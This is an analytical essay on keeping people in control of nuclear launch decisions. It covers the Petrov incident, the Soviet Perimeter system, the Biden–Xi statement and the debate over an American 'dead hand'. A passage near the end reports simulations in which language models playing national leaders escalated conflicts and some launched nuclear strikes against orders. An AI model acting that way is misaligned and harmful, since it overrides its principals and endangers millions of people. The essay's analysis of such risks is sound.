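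On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later explained that he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and didn't fully trust the new system. Soviet radars then detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently misled the satellites.

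Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars even if he had reported an attack. His story also doesn't show that people reliably catch a machine's mistakes. In experiments, most of the radiologists and clinicians who received bad advice did worse because of it, and Petrov thought some of his colleagues would have passed the warning on.

An alarm alone is poor evidence of an attack. If the chance of a real attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 10,000, and a convincing false alarm occurs once every 20 years, there will be about 500 false alarms for each real one. If the chance of an attack rises to 5% in a single month, as it might in a severe crisis, the same alarm would be about 12 times as likely to be real as false. The right response to the same signal therefore depends heavily on the political situation, which satellites can't detect.

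A programmer could make the software treat a report of a five-missile attack as suspect, or wait for radar confirmation, but would have to think of each exception in advance. Tests can likewise include only the false alarms that someone has imagined.

### The Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave an order. In the mid-1980s they deployed Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if they were dead. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet leaders considered but rejected a fully automatic version.

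Perimeter, as former Soviet officials have described it, worked in several steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shaking of the ground.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military command.
4. If it detected explosions and couldn't reach the command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
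5. If those officers went ahead, special rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The system automatically checked the conditions for handing over authority, but people still made the first and last decisions. But the officers might not have had much real choice with the ground shaking and no contact with Moscow.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will happen anyway can wait to see whether the missiles are real, rather than launch as soon as an alarm sounds for fear of losing the ability to retaliate. So automating one step could give a person more time at another. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it couldn't deter an enemy who didn't know about it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

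The United States didn't copy the Soviet launch system. If rivalry alone led to automation, both countries would probably have had fully automatic launch systems by the end of the Cold War.

### Promises to keep a person in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it isn't a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. It doesn't define control, provide for inspections, or include Russia.

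The following month, the annual American defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This comes close to mandating human review, but a statement of policy is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill would have denied money for any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

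The wider system of nuclear agreements has since weakened. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Its expiry ended the last agreed limits on the two largest arsenals, though the treaty did not regulate AI.

The promises also cover only the decision itself. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect command systems across the armed forces, with AI helping to organise and analyse incoming information. One of the plan's priorities is to include nuclear command and communications. A president with five minutes to read an AI summary of an attack would still make the decision personally, but might be unable to check what the software had left out. The review could then be nominal even if everyone had kept their promises.

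### The case for automating retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States might have to automate its nuclear response. They worried that stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons would leave too little time to detect an attack, reach the president and send an order. An enemy that expected its attack to land before the order was sent might be tempted to strike first.

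They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to decisions the president had made in advance. On this view, a person still decides, but calmly and months earlier. They thought the main alternatives, such as preparing to strike first or moving American weapons closer to rivals, had serious dangers of their own. They made the same case again in 2024.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea within weeks. He said he strongly supported military AI but that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. *War on the Rocks*, the website that had published the proposal, also published Luke O'Brien's argument against an American dead hand.

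Submarines are one good reason to doubt that the United States needs software that can order a nuclear launch. Some American missile submarines are always at sea and hard to find, so an enemy that destroyed Washington would still face retaliation. The president therefore doesn't have to order a launch before the incoming missiles land. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that submarines still need a valid order, and an attack might kill everyone able to send one. But the government could instead give more people that authority or build sturdier communications.

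Nobody could show that the automated system was safe enough, either. Suppose again that the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, and that automation would deter every such attack. If an accidental launch is as bad as an attack, the system makes the country safer only if its yearly chance of an accidental launch is below 1 in 10,000. Establishing that from experience with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without an accidental launch. Forty years without one would rule out only a yearly risk above about 7%.

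Simulations are quicker, but their results aren't reassuring. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national leaders. All of them escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Today's models are much more capable and might behave differently, but a simulation can't show what they would do in a real war.

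### Restraint without inspections

Software has taken over more of a drone strike than of a nuclear launch because a country can recover from mistaken drone strikes. An army can change its drone software after a week of mistakes, but one mistaken nuclear launch could start a war that destroys the country. Speed alone doesn't explain the difference, since a person can choose a drone's target before jamming starts, and submarines give a president time to wait. Nor does irreversibility for the victims, since both decisions kill people.

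| | Drone strike | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to an army of waiting for a person | It may miss the target | Small, if submarines can still retaliate |
| Evidence from use | Many strikes a day | None from an actual exchange |
| Cost of one wrong attack | Often a few lives | Possibly millions of lives |
| Can a rival verify human control? | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

Inspections don't distinguish the two cases, because neither has any that would work. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No such measurement exists for software. Two drones could differ only in a setting that lets one attack without approval, and an army could change that setting an hour after the inspectors left.

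If Ukraine alone required a person to approve each drone strike at the last second, it would lose many of its strikes to jamming. Even if Russia claimed to follow the same rule, Ukraine could never be sure that it did. The prediction that countries relying on human control will fall behind is most plausible for drone strikes.

A nuclear power can benefit from keeping a person in charge of launches even if its rival secretly automates, because human control protects it from errors in its own software. If China secretly automated its launch system, the United States would be in more danger from a Chinese false alarm, but automating its own system would add the danger of an American one. That is probably why Biden and Xi could agree on human control without inspections, while the Geneva conference couldn't agree to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons.

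This reasoning assumes that a country could still retaliate without automation. If new sensors made submarines easy to find, or an enemy could cut every link to them, waiting for a person to decide would be much riskier. A government might then automate because it feared losing its deterrent, even without evidence that the machine was safe.
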